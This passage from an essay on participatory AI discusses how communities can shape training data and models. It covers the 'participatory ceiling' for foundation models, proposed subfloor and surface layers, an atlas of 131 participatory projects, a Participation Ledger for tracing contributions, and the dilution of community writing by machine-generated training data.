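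Young and colleagues consider these tensions "not irresolvable but contingent". Companies invested heavily in the infrastructure that commercial AI needed to spread, and they argue that participation could spread too if somebody invested in infrastructure for it. In dataset work this might mean permanent staff in community organisations, shared annotation tools and a standing budget to pay contributors.

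Investment would help with the first difference, and perhaps the second. It is less clear that money would change what companies want from public input. A company that values input only for improving its product could spend ten times as much on consultation and still make every decision itself. Such spending is also uncertain, since Tattle expected funders to reject its methods as too expensive for a dataset larger than 2,000 prompts.

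A bigger process can also lose the local knowledge that made participation useful. In *Participatory AI?*, Young (2025) criticises the community forums that Meta ran with Stanford University, in which thousands of people from around the world discussed questions such as whether users should have romantic relationships with chatbots. Young admires their scale, but finds that discussions in such projects are often very abstract and risk diluting the concerns of the people most affected. Young would start with those people. They are fairly easy to identify for a system with one purpose, such as a diagnostic tool, but a general-purpose model may affect patients, translators and schoolchildren in different ways, and somebody has to decide whose concerns come first.

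### The participatory ceiling

Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, who include Young, are more pessimistic about general-purpose models. They argue in *Participation in the age of foundation models* that there is a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how far affected communities can shape a model meant for almost every use. (A foundation model is a large general model that other people adapt for particular tasks.) They reviewed the ways in which developers and researchers had involved outsiders by early 2024:

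| Method | What outsiders do | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (RLHF) | Rank a model's answers | What counts as a better answer |
| Public rule-making | Propose principles and vote on them | Which principles to keep and how to apply them |
| Red teaming | Search for a model's weaknesses | Whether and how to fix them |
| Work with one profession or group | Write guidelines, tests or datasets | Whether to use them |

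Anthropic asked roughly 1,000 American adults to vote on principles for a chatbot. It kept the principles that most people agreed on and dropped the more divisive ones, such as those on whether to put individual or collective good first. The participants influenced the principles but had no say over the model's other training data or its uses. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about several datasets made with under-represented groups, whose members gave input but had no power over the final model.

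Suresh and colleagues give two reasons for the ceiling. First, companies have little incentive to share control. They answer to shareholders, often aren't liable for what users do with a model, and may fear that a community board would criticise them in public. Second, even if a developer were willing to share control, people know most about their own circumstances, while a general model needs rules for every circumstance. A teacher can judge the risks of an AI tutor in her own classroom, but that knowledge helps her much less if a developer asks whether a model should prioritise being respectful or conveying clear intentions.

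The second reason is weaker for data than for principles. BigScience's participants could recognise Bengali spam or name a good Basque news site without imagining every possible use of BLOOM. The ceiling on participation is probably higher for decisions about sources and filters than for those about how a model should behave everywhere. But Suresh and colleagues are right that openness doesn't remove the need for a central body. Somebody at BigScience still had to combine everyone's choices and decide to fill the gap with OSCAR.

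### Layers between the model and its users

Suresh and colleagues propose putting most participation in two layers above the general model. The middle layer, the "subfloor", serves one field, such as health care or journalism. It holds shared datasets, adapted models and rules, ideally owned by non-profits, unions or local governments. The top layer, the "surface", is a particular product in a particular place.

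They illustrate this with software that listens to medical appointments and writes the notes. In the subfloor, patient organisations would pool recordings of different accents and dialects, adapt a speech recognition model to them, and list the dangers to check for. An organisation in a mainly Black community might ask Black midwives which errors would endanger mothers. A clinic's patients and staff would then decide whether they wanted the software at all. They could use the subfloor's checks and wouldn't have to collect recordings of every dialect themselves.

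The subfloor could also give people some power over the general model. A single journalist has little chance of making a developer pay for using an article, but a union could offer a licensed collection of its members' work, demand the removal of unlicensed copies and negotiate a fee. These case studies are hypothetical, though Suresh and colleagues discussed each with an expert in the field.

Mundt and colleagues give a reason to doubt this arrangement. They compare training to baking a cake, which a baker can decorate afterwards but can't unmix. They cite research suggesting that adjusting a model to people's preferences mainly changes its style and leaves its abilities largely the same. If so, a community working in the upper layers would mainly affect the style of a model trained on data it didn't choose.

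The evidence on fine-tuning is less bleak. Fine-tuning Whisper on only 2.2 hours of stuttered speech roughly halved its errors when people read aloud. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a larger project with 30 community organisations in Montréal. Participants defined 634 concepts of a good public space, which the project reduced to six criteria. Participants then compared pairs of generated street scenes against these criteria, producing 37,710 comparisons for fine-tuning the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. In a later workshop, residents preferred the fine-tuned model's pictures in 700 judgements and the original's in 300, and were neutral in 1,100.

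The fine-tuned model was therefore preferred in 70 per cent of the non-neutral judgements, but in only a third of all judgements. Mushkani treats the neutral answers as a sign that cities should discuss the criteria further instead of training the model harder. They may also mean that the two models' pictures often looked equally good or equally bad.

Some gaps may need outside knowledge no matter how much fine-tuning a developer does. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) describes work in the surface layer with groups such as residents of Kerala, in southern India, who help define how to judge pictures of their own material culture. Its results suggest that this makes the assessments more valid, particularly for objects that appear rarely in training data. When several pictures are accurate, residents can also say which one represents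 them as they wish. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* notes that researchers often have to translate what people say into a usable measure, which limits this kind of work in practice because few communities have researchers to call on.

The layers also don't help people who use a general model directly. Someone who asks a chatbot for a picture of a blind farmer goes through no clinic, union or city government, so only the chatbot's developer can improve the result. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that it could become unclear which layer is responsible for harm, that a subfloor for something as broad as the English language could become as centralised as the companies, and that running a subfloor would take time from people who have little to spare.

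### Where people have taken part so far

Mushkani has also compiled an atlas of 131 participatory AI projects, which gives a rough idea of which decisions people have shared. To qualify, a project must document some way for affected people, their representatives or front-line workers to influence decisions. A project can count at several stages:

| Stage | Projects | Share of the 131 |
|---|---|---|
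| Problem formulation | 85 | 65% |
| Governance | 72 | 55% |
| Evaluation | 57 | 44% |
| Data collection | 37 | 28% |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% |
| Design | 24 | 18% |
| Model training | 16 | 12% |
| Model development | 9 | 7% |

People were more than twice as likely to help define a problem as to help collect the data. This may be partly because people can discuss a problem in an afternoon workshop, whereas collecting data takes months. People who choose the data influence the training even if they don't take part in it, so the low figure for training matters less than it seems.

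Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, warns that the atlas is not a census. The searches used mainly English and German sources, and about half the projects are in North America or Europe. A well-funded project with a website is much easier to find than a village group that keeps its records on paper in another language. The atlas also focuses on public, civic and humanitarian work, so it contains little information about the companies that train the largest models.

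### What leading developers have shared

In 2025 and 2026, some of these companies involved outside communities in making data, but rarely in deciding what their main models learned from. Microsoft went furthest with the Community Libraries, because it accepted the organisations' choices of photographs. However, the libraries are small, other developers are not required to use them, and filtering training data with Community Scorers is still only a suggestion. The members of the Gates Foundation's language coalition, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, have not said that speakers will decide how much of their data goes into any model.

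Tech Policy Press' *Participatory AI Forging Shared Frameworks for Action* describes a scale called Democracy Levels, developed by Aviv Ovadya and others. At the lower levels, a public process informs a decision that a company makes alone. The article places a few early company experiments at these levels. At higher levels, the company must follow the result of the process. No large-scale project has reached the level at which the process governs itself.

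Developers keep most details of their training data secret, so they might consult people without announcing it. But outsiders can't check a private consultation, and a company that advertised one without showing its results would risk being accused of participation-washing.

It would cost a company little to adopt BigScience's method of setting filters. If it hired ten speakers of each of 100 languages for five days to examine samples and set thresholds, it would pay for 5,000 working days, one twenty-thousandth of the time needed for 2.5 million libraries. The speakers would have real power only if the company agreed in advance to use their thresholds, or at least to publish its reasons for overruling them.

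### A ledger of contributions and changes

People who advise a developer may never find out whether it acted on their advice, even if it promised to. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a "Participation Ledger", a public or shared record that links each contribution to any changes it led to.

Suppose residents at a planning workshop notice that an image generator keeps drawing parks without continuous wheelchair paths. The ledger would include their complaint and the terms of consent and payment. The maintainers would record the change they made in response, such as new training pictures. They would also add a test, made up of prompts and instructions for judging the results. They would run it before and after the change and on every later version, so they would notice if an update brought the problem back.

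Two further mechanisms are meant to give the record some practical effect. A "Capability Voucher" lets an authorised community representative ask for a function to be paused or restricted, for example until it passes the test again. "Participation Credits" can entitle contributors to further payment when their test catches a new fault. Both work only in an organisation that has agreed to them. A city could write them into its contract with a software supplier and refuse any update that fails the test. It could switch off the image generator in its own planning office, but it couldn't make the supplier retrain the underlying model.

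Mushkani examined the public documents of four urban AI projects and found that none fully specified how contributions had led to changes. Only one stated its terms of payment. These gaps show why a ledger might be useful, but nobody has yet run one in a working public service. Mushkani has checked only that software can store and validate the records.

For a large model, a ledger would be much better suited to recording changes to rules than to individual items. Nobody could measure how one photograph in a billion affected a model, but a few speakers can easily see how a new threshold changed a sample of Swahili pages. Maintainers would write their own account of what they changed and why, so outsiders would still need to rerun the tests. An organisation could also fill in every field and still ignore the advice. A permanent record of who complained could expose people or make it harder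 for them to withdraw, and some might submit poor tests to collect credits.

### When models write the training data

BigScience tried to keep machine-generated text out of ROOTS. In 2021, such text was mostly pages written to attract search engines. Some developers now add generated data on purpose. Mundt and colleagues cite Microsoft's Phi models and OpenAI's DALL-E 3 as examples, and describe a continuing debate about when such data helps and when it does harm.

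Generated data can dilute what a community contributes. Suppose a community's own writing makes up 0.1 per cent of all human text, and that a model writes in this way half as often as it met such writing in training. A developer builds the next dataset from 40 per cent human text and 60 per cent text written by the previous model. The community's share becomes

0.4 × 0.1% + 0.6 × 0.05% = 0.07%

If every later developer does the same, the share settles at about 0.057 per cent, because new human text keeps replenishing it. Without any human text, the share would halve with each generation of models. The figures are invented, but they show that the proportion of human text matters as well as its content. A community could reasonably ask a developer to publish that proportion, or to guarantee a minimum amount of human writing in the community's language.

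The opposite effect is also possible, because a developer can tell a model to write more about a neglected subject, and a few hundred examples chosen by a community could serve as patterns for millions of new ones. Any error in the process would multiply too. In a project with 400 pictures, someone can notice that GPT-4o's prompt for the blind shop owner didn't mention her memory, and correct it. If a model wrote captions for a billion pictures and routinely left out this kind of detail, a model trained on those captions would have little chance to learn it.

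The Community Library project already combined human and machine work in this way, with people at the start and the end. Communities could do the same in much larger projects by supplying the examples and instructions, then checking a sample of the output. If a model such as a Community Scorer did the checking, people would still have to compare some of its ratings with their own, because its mistakes would otherwise affect every dataset it filtered.

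Generated data also makes the terms of use harder to apply. A caption written by a model that learned from a community's photographs has no licence, Traditional Knowledge Label or item number attached. If a family withdraws a photograph, the developer may have no way of finding the generated examples that drew on it. A developer can record which examples it gave a model to imitate when generating each batch of data, and delete the batch if someone withdraws one of them, but it can't do the same for everything the model learned from in its original training.
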